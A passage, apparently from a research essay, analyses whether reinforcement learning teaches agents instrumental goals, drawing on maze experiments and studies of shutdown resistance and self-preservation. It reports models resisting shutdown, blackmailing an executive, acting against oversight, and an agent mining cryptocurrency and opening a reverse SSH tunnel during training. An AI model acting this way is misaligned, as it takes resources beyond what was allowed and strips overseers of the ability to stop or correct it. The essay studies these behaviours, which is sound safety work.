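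With standard training, which draws mazes at random from the mixture, the agent kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of its training mazes had a surplus. The threshold varies with the task. In another of their environments, a mouse has to find cheese that usually sits on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough to stop the mouse from going to the dish instead. For CoinRun, the earlier team found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures.

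Rare counterexamples have little effect because training maximizes an average. Suppose an agent that collects every key loses half its possible reward in mazes with surplus keys and nothing in other mazes. If 1% of mazes have a surplus, the habit lowers the average by only 0.5% of the possible reward, and an algorithm that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct it. If 10% do, the loss is 5%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of levels where pursuing the wrong goal loses reward is no larger than the amount by which training may fall short of the optimum, a policy that pursues that goal everywhere can still count as nearly optimal.

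They also tested training methods that select mazes with high regret, a large gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that over-collects keys has high regret in mazes with surplus keys, so these methods should present those mazes more often. One such method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the mazes it selects. When it could calculate the best possible return exactly, ACCEL largely prevented over-collecting, even if only one maze in 100,000 initially had surplus keys.

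Developers can't normally calculate the best possible return, so a more realistic version of ACCEL used the highest return any attempt had achieved in each maze. In the key mazes, this did worse than choosing mazes at random. When a maze has only three chests, an agent seldom opens many of them by luck. The estimate of the best possible return was therefore too low, and the method didn't single out the mazes that would have corrected the habit.

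These results support Thorstad's reply that broad training makes an agent less likely to mistake a means for an end. This holds only if the training tasks include cases where the means is useless, often enough for the waste to noticeably lower the average reward. Training on many varied mazes without surplus keys doesn't help, as the original experiment showed with 100,000 mazes.

### Resource acquisition by language models

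Both key experiments used small networks that could only play simple games. The evidence from language models is less controlled. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports an incident during the training of ROME, a language-model agent for coding and other work with tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the developers' training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

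The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred, and when the team matched the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had diverted graphics processors, the chips used to train models, to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance it had set up a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer get past a firewall. The agent hadn't been prompted to do either, and the tasks didn't require it.

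*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. But mining would be instrumental only if it helped the agent complete its tasks, and the developers describe no way it could have. A unit test doesn't check for cryptocurrency, and mining takes computing capacity away from training. If reward had reinforced mining, mining should also have become more common as training went on, but the team saw the violations come and go with no clear pattern over time. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the team gives no rates.

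The incident therefore shows that a language-model agent can acquire a resource during training without being asked. It doesn't show that the agent learned to do so from that training, since it might, for example, have reproduced scripts from its pretraining text. In response, the team built tasks with hidden security hazards, such as a coding job in which changing a protected system file looks like a convenient shortcut. They paired these tasks with examples of safe behaviour for later training.

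In text-based games, reward is more closely tied to acquisition. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pan and others, in which language models fine-tuned to maximize a game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. This fits the survival-game row of the table, where agents score partly by gaining resources and influence. The finding is much weaker evidence about tasks such as code repair, where neither usually affects the result.

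Perez and others found in 2022 that larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, expressed a greater desire to acquire resources. This finding concerns only what the models said when asked about themselves. Human raters might have rewarded ambitious-sounding answers even if no model had ever gained by acquiring something.

### Getting and using, but not keeping

A reset ends the run and removes the resources and information the agent gathered during it. The keys disappear when a maze ends, and the next business starts with a new bank balance. Unless a saved note or something similar links two episodes, an agent can benefit from what it gathers only by using it before the episode ends.

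Whether accumulating a resource within the episode raises the score depends on the scoring rule. If a simulated business is scored on its final bank balance, every unspent dollar adds to the score, and the agent should stop buying stock that it can't sell before the episode ends. If the same business is scored on the number of orders delivered, money left over at the end is wasted. Even under the first rule, the reward comes from the balance on the final day, not from keeping the money for a later run.

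Bootstrapping complicates this slightly, because when a time limit cuts an episode short, the critic's estimate will include the value of chests that the agent could still have opened with the keys in its inventory. The agent then has a reason to hold useful keys at the cut-off, but not useless ones, provided the critic's estimates distinguish between them.

Gathering also takes time. A coding agent with a step limit has fewer commands left for the repair after each file it opens, and the fifth file is usually less informative than the first. Suppose the first file raises the chance of passing by 20 percentage points, and each further file raises it by half as much as the one before. Suppose also that opening any file lowers the chance by 2 points, because the agent becomes more likely to reach the limit. The fourth file is then still just worth opening, since it adds 2.5 points, but the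 fifth adds only 1.25. Training would reinforce opening the first four and discourage opening the fifth.

Agents can also gather too much information for reasons other than reward. The ROME team compared kinds of data for supervised fine-tuning and found that examples of pure reasoning, with no real tool use, tended to make the agent repeat tool calls unnecessarily. Someone who saw only the finished agent might mistake those repeated calls for a learned tendency to seek information.

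Training probably rewards finding information more regularly than acquiring resources, because most tasks with tools contain something the agent needs to find out, and few contain a scarce resource it can acquire. An agent seems more likely to keep pursuing resources than information after they stop being useful, and the key mazes suggest why. The agent in those mazes never encountered a useless key in training, whereas a coding agent often opens irrelevant files, so training has many chances to penalize unnecessary reading. It will do so only if the extra reading lowers the agent's expected score. Under a pass-or-fail reward with a generous step limit, an agent that opens ten unnecessary files and still passes scores the same as one that opens only what it needs.

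## Why models may avoid shutdown without having been rewarded for it

The key-collecting agent had been rewarded for picking up keys long before it encountered useless ones, but a language model that avoids shutdown may never have been rewarded for doing so. If it keeps working after being told it is about to be switched off, there are at least four possible explanations besides training tasks that regularly reward self-continuity.

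| Route | Where the behaviour comes from | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished task | The model works out that it can't finish if it stops | Letting it finish first, or telling it that stopping has priority |
| Generalization | A goal learned on other tasks favours staying on in a new situation | Training episodes that include shutdown |
| Imitation | Text in which people or fictional machines defend their own existence | Different training text, or a different role in the prompt |
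| Misdesigned reward | A reward meant for something else that grows as the run gets longer | Correcting the reward |

With a misdesigned reward, training does reward staying on, but only by accident. The other three routes need no such reward at all.

### Reasoning from an unfinished task

Suppose a user asks the coding agent to fix a bug, and halfway through the agent reads that its machine will shut down the next time it runs the tests. The agent can work out that the shutdown would prevent it from submitting the patch. To do so, it needs a goal from the prompt and a rough idea of what a shutdown does, but it doesn't need to value its own operation.

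Training may still contribute indirectly to shutdown avoidance. Coding agents often meet obstacles such as missing libraries and failing scripts, and those that find a way round them pass more tests. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), Palisade Research, which studies shutdown resistance, has suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may encourage models to work around obstacles even when this means ignoring some of their instructions. A model that had learned to do this might treat a shutdown notice as another obstacle, even if its training had never included such a notice.

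Thorstad points out that a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on would do harm, or at least that the person no longer wants the task finished. An agent that cares about avoiding harm or doing what the person wants should then stop, even though its original instructions gave it a reason to continue. This argument is strongest when the request is clear. A line of program output announcing a shutdown reveals much less about what the user wants than a direct instruction does, so a model that reasons this way should comply more often as the instruction becomes more explicit.

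### Generalizing to a situation outside training

Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that enters a situation it never met in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to other new states. They ask how many of the goals that fit the agent's training would make it avoid the shutdown.

The off state can give its reward only once, because nothing follows it. The proof compares it with recurrent states, which some policy is certain to return to. The simplest kind is a state where the agent can stay indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 times the state's reward.

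Suppose a goal assigns 10 to the off state and 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to four such recurrent states. Staying on is worth at most 10 × 0.5 = 5, which is less than 10, so the agent prefers to shut down. Swapping the rewards of the off state and the first recurrent state makes shutting down worth 0.5 and staying on worth 100, so the agent avoids shutdown. Both goals fit the training record equally well, because the agent visited none of these states during training.

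The same swap works with each of the other three recurrent states, so one goal that favours shutdown yields four that oppose it. No two shutdown-favouring goals produce the same swapped goal, which means that the count holds for the whole set. With *n* suitable recurrent states, at least this share of the goals leads the agent to avoid shutdown:

n / (n + 1)

The share is 80% for n = 4 and 90% for n = 9. A higher discount factor can make more recurrent states suitable, because later rewards then lose less of their value.

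The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal that a reward function can represent, and it is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training.
- The numbers of possible states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative, since negative rewards can make an early ending the better choice.
- The discount factor is high enough for at least one recurrent state to be worth more than a single visit.
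- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knows from training, and it never visited the off state in training.

The assumption about the off state is hard to reconcile with ordinary episodic training. The coding agent's run has ended after each of the thousands of patches it has submitted. If the agent treats a shutdown as the same kind of ending, training has already limited which rewards that ending can have, and the swapped goal may no longer fit the training. The proof would then fail, although most of the remaining goals might still favour staying on. The proof also requires a goal that counts rewards indefinitely into the future, whereas every return in the agent's training stopped at the end of an episode.

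Thorstad disputes the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. In his example, someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably also leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one before. If the assumption held, an agent with the same experience would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to leave it alone, and the chance of leaving it alone would fall further with every extra thing the agent could do with it. Thorstad argues that current models instead form representations of things like theft and apply them to new cases, so a model could likewise infer that it should honour a new kind of shutdown request.

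The objection is a convincing reason not to read 80% as the probability that a trained model will avoid shutdown. But it doesn't show how a model will generalize, which depends on what kind of situation the model treats a shutdown as. A model will probably comply if it treats the shutdown as a user's instruction, since developers train models heavily to follow instructions, but it may try to get around the shutdown if it treats it as a fault interrupting a job. Thorstad accepts that current training may give models little experience of shutdown requests and that adding some would improve safety.

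### Imitating human text

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict a large amount of human writing. People in that writing argue against losing their jobs, and machines in fiction refuse to be turned off. A model could reproduce this behaviour when a prompt puts it in a similar role.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, showed that training on text alone can be enough to make a model avoid shutdown. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on written answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. One answer to "Are you alive?" was that the model was not biologically alive, but that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The training was supervised, so it never rewarded the model for staying on.

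They then had another model talk with the tested model in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, while a judge model scored the tested model's self-preservation from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the tested model was a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available throughout the migration. The judge scored this 8 because the model clearly advocated for staying available, but didn't refuse or deceive.

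The version of the training text with the most explicit first-person reasons for continuing produced the highest average. The comparison version left out the model's personal stake but still recommended continuation on practical grounds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The experiment also used specially written text, and ordinary pretraining text might have a much weaker effect.

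Training on text can also make a model less likely to resist shutdown. In an Anthropic test, a model with an assigned goal discovers that an executive plans to shut it down, and the researchers have removed the less harmful ways of reaching the goal. Chin reports that in 2026 Anthropic reduced the rate of blackmail in this test from 65% to 19% by training on examples of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI. More recent Claude models have blackmail rates at or near zero. The scenario threatens both the model's operation and its assigned goal, so the drop could reflect a change in how the model responds to either threat.

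The earliest evidence came from questionnaires. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) summarizes a 2022 report by Perez and others that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and that models with more training on human feedback expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown. In this training, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. Raters may have preferred answers that expressed a wish to avoid shutdown, as with answers that expressed a desire for resources, even though no model gained reward by staying on.

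### Rewarding steps towards shutdown

A reward function learned from people's choices can score their means as if they were ends, as in the example of Alice and her vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyses the consequences in a three-state environment. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal state with a large reward, and returns to the common state.

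Suppose the goal is worth 20 and an agent trying to leave the common state succeeds, on average, once in a hundred steps. A full cycle then takes an average of 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned function mistakenly gives the intermediate state +1, the cycle appears to earn about 0.21 per step, while waiting in the intermediate state appears to earn 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. The paper proves that even slightly mixing means and ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

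In the paper's shutdown example, the human's goal is for the agent to shut down. The learned reward function may also reward useful steps towards shutdown, such as saving its work. But the agent can repeat these steps, whereas it can enter the off state only once. Suppose each preparatory step earns 0.1 and shutting down earns 1. An agent that shuts down immediately earns 1, while one that prepares for 99 steps first earns 10.9. The reward meant to bring about shutdown has become a reward for staying on, and it meets all three requirements for reinforcing the continuation of the current run.

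The paper describes this agent as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. That seems too strong, because the agent would have no reason to stay on if the preparatory steps stopped earning reward. The example is also hypothetical. The paper's closest experimental case comes from earlier work on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely instead of fetching the key that would have completed the level and ended the game.

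### Shutdown notices in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance that Thorstad discusses. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, a message told the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

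Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when told that the instruction took priority over everything else.

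Chin gives a very different figure for Grok 4, about 90% under strengthened instructions. The two accounts may describe different versions of the prompt, but the effect of instructions on Grok 4 remains uncertain. The accounts are consistent on o3. Chin reports that in an earlier series of trials, o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply and in 7 of 100 with one.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated the same kind of test in 2025. They counted even a short look around before shutting down as non-compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs without advance warning and in 84% when the prompt had told it to allow a shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took precedence over the mathematics and explained how to shut down, compliance reached 100%, and the same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini. As Thorstad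 notes, the non-compliance also disappeared when the models were told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

In a further control, the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. With no resistance in that many runs, it is unlikely that the true rate is above about 0.3% for Gemini or 0.6% for each of the others. These models had no detectable tendency to prolong the run once the task was done, although they could still have a weak preference for continuing that a direct request to stop overrides.

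Researchers disagree about how to interpret the effect of clearer instructions. Some think the original prompts were ambiguous and the models were trying to do what they had been asked. Critics reply that a model that resists shutdown until told not to has still worked out that staying on helps with its task, and merely gives more weight to explicit instructions. They expect this reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Both sides describe staying on as a means of doing the task, so neither interpretation suggests that the models have an intrinsic goal of survival.

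According to Chin, Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again. Whether a model runs again has no bearing on the mathematics problems it is solving, so reasoning about the task can't easily explain the difference. Imitation could explain it, since characters in stories fight hardest to avoid permanent endings. A model might also read the warning as a sign that the shutdown was part of the puzzle. The warning about being wiped and replaced had no such effect in the DeepMind tests, but the instructions in those tests were already unambiguous.

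Chin also describes tests from late 2024 in which OpenAI's o1 was given a strongly worded goal and learned from messages it found that it would soon be replaced. It acted to preserve itself in about 2% of tests and acted against the system monitoring it in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it acted against oversight in less than 1% of tests. This drop again suggests that the goal in the prompt was an important cause.

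*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) directly varied how useful instrumental behaviour, such as self-preservation, was for completing a task. The benchmark gives agents realistic, low-stakes command-line tasks and measures how often they behave this way. Eight versions of the setting vary features such as monitoring, permission, the clarity of the instructions and whether an honest path is blocked. The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points, when the behaviour was necessary to complete the task. Emphasizing that success was critical had no comparable effect. The increase measures how much the needs of the task contribute to the behaviour. Any intrinsic goal would have to show up in the rate that remains when the behaviour is useless for the task.

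### Replacement without a task to finish

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested for self-preservation without an unfinished task. Models were asked whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average on standard tests. Each model judged the same pair of systems twice, once as the system already in use and once as its proposed replacement. The decision affected whether a deployed model would stay in use, rather than whether a single run would continue.

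The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old one, but installing the new system when it plays the new one. A model that judged only by the scores would have a rate of zero. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%.

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 20.3% |
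| GPT-5.2-Chat | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 76.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |

A model could also get a high rate by arguing for whichever side the prompt assigned to it. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this by asking each model to judge the same pairs as an outside evaluator. Models playing the replacement mostly agreed with their judgments as evaluator, but the models with the highest rates often disagreed with those judgments when playing the existing system. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from resisting replacement. But a model playing an employee asked to speak for the existing system might resist in the same way, and the experiment didn't test that role.

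Other results don't fit well with a goal of keeping the deployed model in service. The researchers repeated the test using real models' names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger scores. Either replacement would have ended Gemini 2.5 Pro's deployment. A preference for a successor with similar goals could explain the difference, and so could brand loyalty learned from text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any challenger, including some with lower scores, so a low self-preservation rate doesn't always reflect good judgement.

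Wording mattered here too. Telling Qwen3-30B-Instruct that the new system was a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered its rate from 76.6% to 67.9%, and telling it to accept replacement lowered the rate to 32.1%. Migliarini and colleagues take the remainder as evidence of a robust objective that competes with instructions. It could equally come from a model that follows conflicting instructions badly, and they list as a limitation that the rate doesn't reveal underlying motives.

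Comparing a model's own shutdown with that of another process would help to separate self-preservation from a general reluctance to stop things. Davaripour gave a very small model simulated choices of both kinds, then altered its internal activity to make it accept shutdown more often. This changed its choice from continuing to stopping in only four scenarios, and only with the answers in one of the two orders tested. All four scenarios concerned the model's own shutdown, but if both kinds were equally easy to change, that would happen by chance one time in sixteen.

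None of these experiments isolates an intrinsic goal of survival. A test equivalent to the surplus keys would need an agent that had finished its task, had no instruction to stop or continue, and could keep running only by giving something up. If the agent regularly gave something up to keep itself running, but not to keep another process running, neither the task nor a general preference for leaving things on could easily explain its choice. It could still be imitating a character that values survival. The control in which models had already finished their answers is the closest to this test, and all three models accepted shutdown.

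### Before and after reinforcement learning

Even when a model clearly seeks survival, researchers need to test it before and after reinforcement learning to tell whether the training caused the behavior. Migliarini and colleagues compare two versions of Qwen3-30B built on the same base model. The self-preservation rate was 76.6% for the Instruct version and 33.2% for the Thinking version, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

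The difference between the two 30B versions may not show that reinforcement learning reduces the bias, because they also differ in how much they write before answering. Migliarini and colleagues found an equally large gap within a single model, Qwen3-8B, which had a rate of 41.6% with reasoning switched on and 85.6% with it switched off. Reasoning at test time could therefore account for the whole difference between the 30B versions. Some models also recognized in their reasoning that they were taking a test of self-preservation, which may have affected their answers.

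Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers released its weights from different points in training. The model went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They gave the model at 16 points in training the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark, which cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and several kinds of deception. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response contained the relevant kind of instrumental reasoning.

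| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | Share of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference optimization | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues emphasize the rise to step 200 and the later fall below the starting point. The fall from supervised fine-tuning to the final model is statistically significant, although the paper's abstract and main text give slightly different p-values. The early rise is less certain. The copies tested just before and after step 200 produced 26 and 29 instrumental responses, so the peak of 35 may be partly noise. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at step 200, compared with 88% at the end. Much of the rise also came before reinforcement learning, during preference optimization.

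The count fell from 29 to 9 between the second and last rows of the table, which is the relevant comparison for reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter version also improved, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end, but without intermediate results it isn't clear how much of that change came from reinforcement learning. Neither model's results support the idea that rewarding correct answers steadily strengthens instrumental behaviour.

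Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding checked answers in mathematics or coding gives a model little direct incentive to preserve itself. This agrees with the earlier analysis of per-episode credit, but a missing incentive alone would leave the rate unchanged. The fall must have another cause, such as updates from one kind of prompt changing responses to another through shared weights. The test also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. If reinforcement learning made the model reason for longer, more of its responses may have been cut off before they reached a plan. That would lower the count even if the model would eventually have proposed the same plans.

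The benchmark measures what a model writes about a described situation, and the model had no run of its own to protect. The paper also doesn't report the shutdown prompts separately. The 76 prompts are spread across six categories, so the fall from 29 to 9 could have come mostly from the other five categories.

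## What longer agent tasks change

Developers now train some agents on tasks that take hundreds of actions, and future tasks may take thousands. A longer episode can add reward for staying on when something might stop the run early, the agent can make this less likely, and the developers count a stopped run as a failure. But if every run ends after 5,000 steps whatever the agent does, the agent gains no reward by trying to protect the run, just as it would gain none with a 50-step limit.

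Training under a fixed limit can even teach an agent to finish its work earlier. *ScienceIDE* (2026) trained agents to work on scientific software. In one training run, the share of attempts that ran out of budget fell from 39.5% to 6.6%, while the average length fell from 34.7 turns to 24.5 and the average reward almost doubled. *SWE-Master* reports the opposite trend: attempts grew longer as the reward rose. In both cases the agent's score depended on its work, and whether shorter or longer attempts scored higher depended on the task.

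### A small risk at every step

Suppose each step of the coding task carries a 0.1% chance of a fatal interruption, and the agent can halve this risk by protecting its run. An uninterrupted run passes the tests 60% of the time, or 59% if the agent spends some of its effort on protection. The chance that a run of *T* steps escapes interruption is 0.999^T without protection and 0.9995^T with it. The last two columns show how protecting the run changes average reward under two ways of scoring interrupted runs.

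| Steps | Runs completed without protection | Runs completed with protection | Change if interrupted runs score 0 | Change if they are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.0% | 99.0% | −0.004 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 60.6% | +0.137 | −0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 8.2% | +0.044 | −0.01 |

At 20 steps, the small loss of reward from protection outweighs its benefit. At 1,000 steps, the net benefit is almost seven times as large as in the example where a cleanup script stopped one run in 20. The difference would also become detectable much sooner in training. If the agent protects one run in a hundred, the difference is as large as its standard error after about 1,200 attempts, compared with about 60,000 in the earlier example.

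The gain from protection grows with run length only up to about 1,390 steps, where protection raises completion from 25% to 50%. If *x* is the chance of completing a run with protection, the chance without it is almost exactly *x*², so protection adds *x* − *x*², which is largest when *x* is one half. In much longer runs, hardly any attempt finishes either way. At 5,000 steps, about 97% of groups of eight unprotected attempts would contain no pass, and such groups give GRPO no training signal. Developers would have to deal with the interruptions before they could train on the task.

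As in the cleanup-script example, the incentive for protection disappears when developers leave interrupted runs out of the training update. Protection then has a small downside and no benefit, however long the task is.

Much of the incentive returns if interrupted runs still count towards the group average. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a method for training research agents, includes runs that exceed a limit on tokens or turns in this average. If the same rule applied to interruptions at 1,000 steps, and each interrupted run counted as 0, the average would be about 0.22 when protection is rare. Every passing run would then have a large advantage, and a larger share of protected runs than unprotected runs would last long enough to pass. Training would still favour protection, but the incentive would be about 60% as strong as it was originally.

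### Faults in training systems

In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how small fault rates add up over a long attempt. They injected faults into an existing training setup with a probability of 0.5%. The faults affected about 9% of attempts, enough to visibly change the model's validation scores. If the risk was independent at each step, these figures correspond to about 19 steps per attempt. They chose the fault rate themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often faults occur in ordinary training.

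Many developers try to avoid scoring such faults as failures. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a coding model trained partly on hardware designs, where GPU failures, compiler crashes and dropped requests could stop the scoring program from reaching a verdict. Scoring these cases as 0 penalized the model for equipment failures. The training system now retries the scoring and, if there is still no verdict, leaves the attempt out of both the group average and the update. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) likewise describes a system that separates missing scores from valid but unsuccessful attempts.

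An agent can't prevent a GPU failure or a dropped request, so it would have little reason to protect its run even if runs with these faults scored 0. But a simulation may time out because the agent's own code is slow, and leaving out every run that times out removes the incentive to write faster code.

Leaving runs out also becomes less practical as tasks get longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many sound attempts hit a length cap. The software excluded them all, which removed most of the batch and left too few attempts in each group to compare. The reward stopped improving until the developers raised the cap. In the 5,000-step example, excluding interrupted runs would discard more than 99% of the unprotected attempts. Developers who train on very long tasks therefore have a strong reason to let interrupted runs continue.

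### Pausing a run and changing the weights

Even without faults, long attempts hold up training, because the quick ones finish first and leave expensive hardware idle. One response is to pause the slow attempts. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that used this method, called partial rollouts, and for which training with longer contexts was a key ingredient. As the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the system limits how much text an attempt can generate in one round of training, stores the unfinished attempt, and resumes it in a later round. This made it practical to train with contexts of 128,000 tokens. DeepScaleR, another project in the survey, cut attempts off instead, and raised its limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000 as training went on.

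Training has usually changed the model's weights by the time a paused attempt resumes. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes this for a trillion-scale reasoning model, whose unfinished attempts stay in a buffer until the updated policy continues them. One attempt can therefore contain actions by several versions of the model.

*TeleChat to Xing4* gives the sequence for agents that use tools:

1. The controller stops accepting new requests to the model and interrupts any text in progress.
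2. It waits until the old version has stopped running.
3. It installs the new weights and accepts requests again.
4. Each agent continues its task with its earlier responses and tool results still in place.

The interruption itself earns no reward or penalty, and the unfinished part can't enter the training data by itself. The update uses the whole attempt once it has a score. Because an older version chose some of the actions, the system stores the probability that this version gave to each token and corrects for the difference. It does so with an importance ratio:

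ratio = (probability under the weights now in training) / (probability under the weights that chose the token)

If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.25, the token's advantage is multiplied by the ratio, 1.25, within the limits set by clipping. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) also combines pausing with a correction of this kind. The correction gets less reliable as the versions drift apart, so Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, discard attempts generated with weights that lag too far behind. They note that training such agents typically takes weeks or months.

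When a run is paused and resumed after a weight update, the run continues even though the values in the agent's weights have changed. Continuity of the run is easy to confuse with continuity of those values. The agent loses no reward when its weights change and can't prevent the change, so this kind of training doesn't reward resistance to being updated. It doesn't train acceptance of updates either, because the agent never has a choice.

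However, if the old version starts a repair before the update and the new version finishes it, the old version's actions still receive some of the credit for the reward. In principle, this favours leaving work in a state that a later version can use. The effect is probably weak, because the new version reads the same history and differs only slightly from the old one.

### Replacing a full context with a summary

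A long attempt can also fill the model's context. Context compaction replaces most of that text with a summary so the attempt can continue. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) made the summaries part of what the model learns. One of their coding agents had a context of 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 remained, the agent was instructed to summarize its work. It then continued in a new context containing its general instructions, the summary and its last two steps. It could do this three times, so a single attempt could use at most four contexts, or 320,000 tokens.

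There is no separate score for a good summary. The reward at the end of the task applies to the summaries as well as to the other actions, and a critic estimates the advantage of each token. For an early part of the attempt, the method scales this advantage by the amount of text that follows:

adjusted advantage = (γλ)^N · (advantage calculated within that part)

The advantage is multiplied by (γλ)^*N*, where *N* is the number of tokens the agent produces in later parts of the task, and γ and λ are constants that control how quickly credit fades with distance. If γλ is 0.99999, for example, 50,000 later tokens would reduce the advantage to 61% of its value. A summary can therefore receive credit for a success several contexts later, but not for anything that happens after the task ends.

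An agent's success can depend on the quality of its summaries. When Li and colleagues kept the same coding agent but changed the model that wrote its summaries, its success rate on a set of real software faults ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They also trained one model, GLM-4.5-Air, with and without reward for its summaries. With the reward, it solved 66.4% of the software faults instead of 64.5%, and 26.2% of a set of command-line tasks instead of 21.7%. The gain on software faults is smaller than the variation between repeated tests. The change in the summaries was clearer, as they became longer and more detailed with the reward and shorter without it. The method is now part of training GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model.

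The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, with a similar procedure. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the final reward makes summaries that enabled success more likely and summaries that lost critical information less likely. Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for a carefully written summarizing prompt, and they halved the errors that compaction caused. In a test that involved getting the game *Doom* to run on a simulated processor, an early version worked for 170 turns. One of its summaries listed what it had built, which errors it had fixed and what was still broken, and left the remaining work "for the next assistant".

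In a 170-step task, halving a 0.1% risk of interruption per step would raise the completion rate from 84% to 92%. Documented training tasks would therefore be long enough for an agent to earn more reward by protecting its run from interruption, if the risk were that high, the agent could reduce it, and interrupted runs scored 0. Compaction replaces a nearly full context with a summary and the run then continues, so it isn't an interruption of this kind. An agent can gain by using its context sparingly, but if the summary contains everything it needs, it gains nothing by trying to prevent compaction.

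*RECAP* (2026) adds a more direct reward for continuity. It compares the agent's behaviour after compaction with how it would have behaved with its original context, and gives more credit to summaries that change the behaviour less. This preserves the course of the work, including any mistaken plan. A summary that led the agent to abandon a bad plan could score worse on this measure, although the separate reward for finishing the task would count in its favour. The reward has no term for how long the process runs, and the trained agents used fewer tokens and tool calls.

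### Keeping the task recoverable

The summary of the *Doom* task would have been useful to any competent model that took over the work. An agent keeps a task recoverable by leaving the files, notes and test results somebody else would need to finish it. This can save a repair from an interruption, and it makes shutting the agent down less disruptive. An agent can also protect the repair by making its own process less likely to stop, but that makes the agent harder to shut down.

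Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a run's state, show how far the first behaviour can replace the second. Take the 1,000-step task again, but let the system start over after every interruption until one run gets to the end. If *h* is the risk per step, the expected number of steps is:

((1 − h)^(−T) − 1) / h

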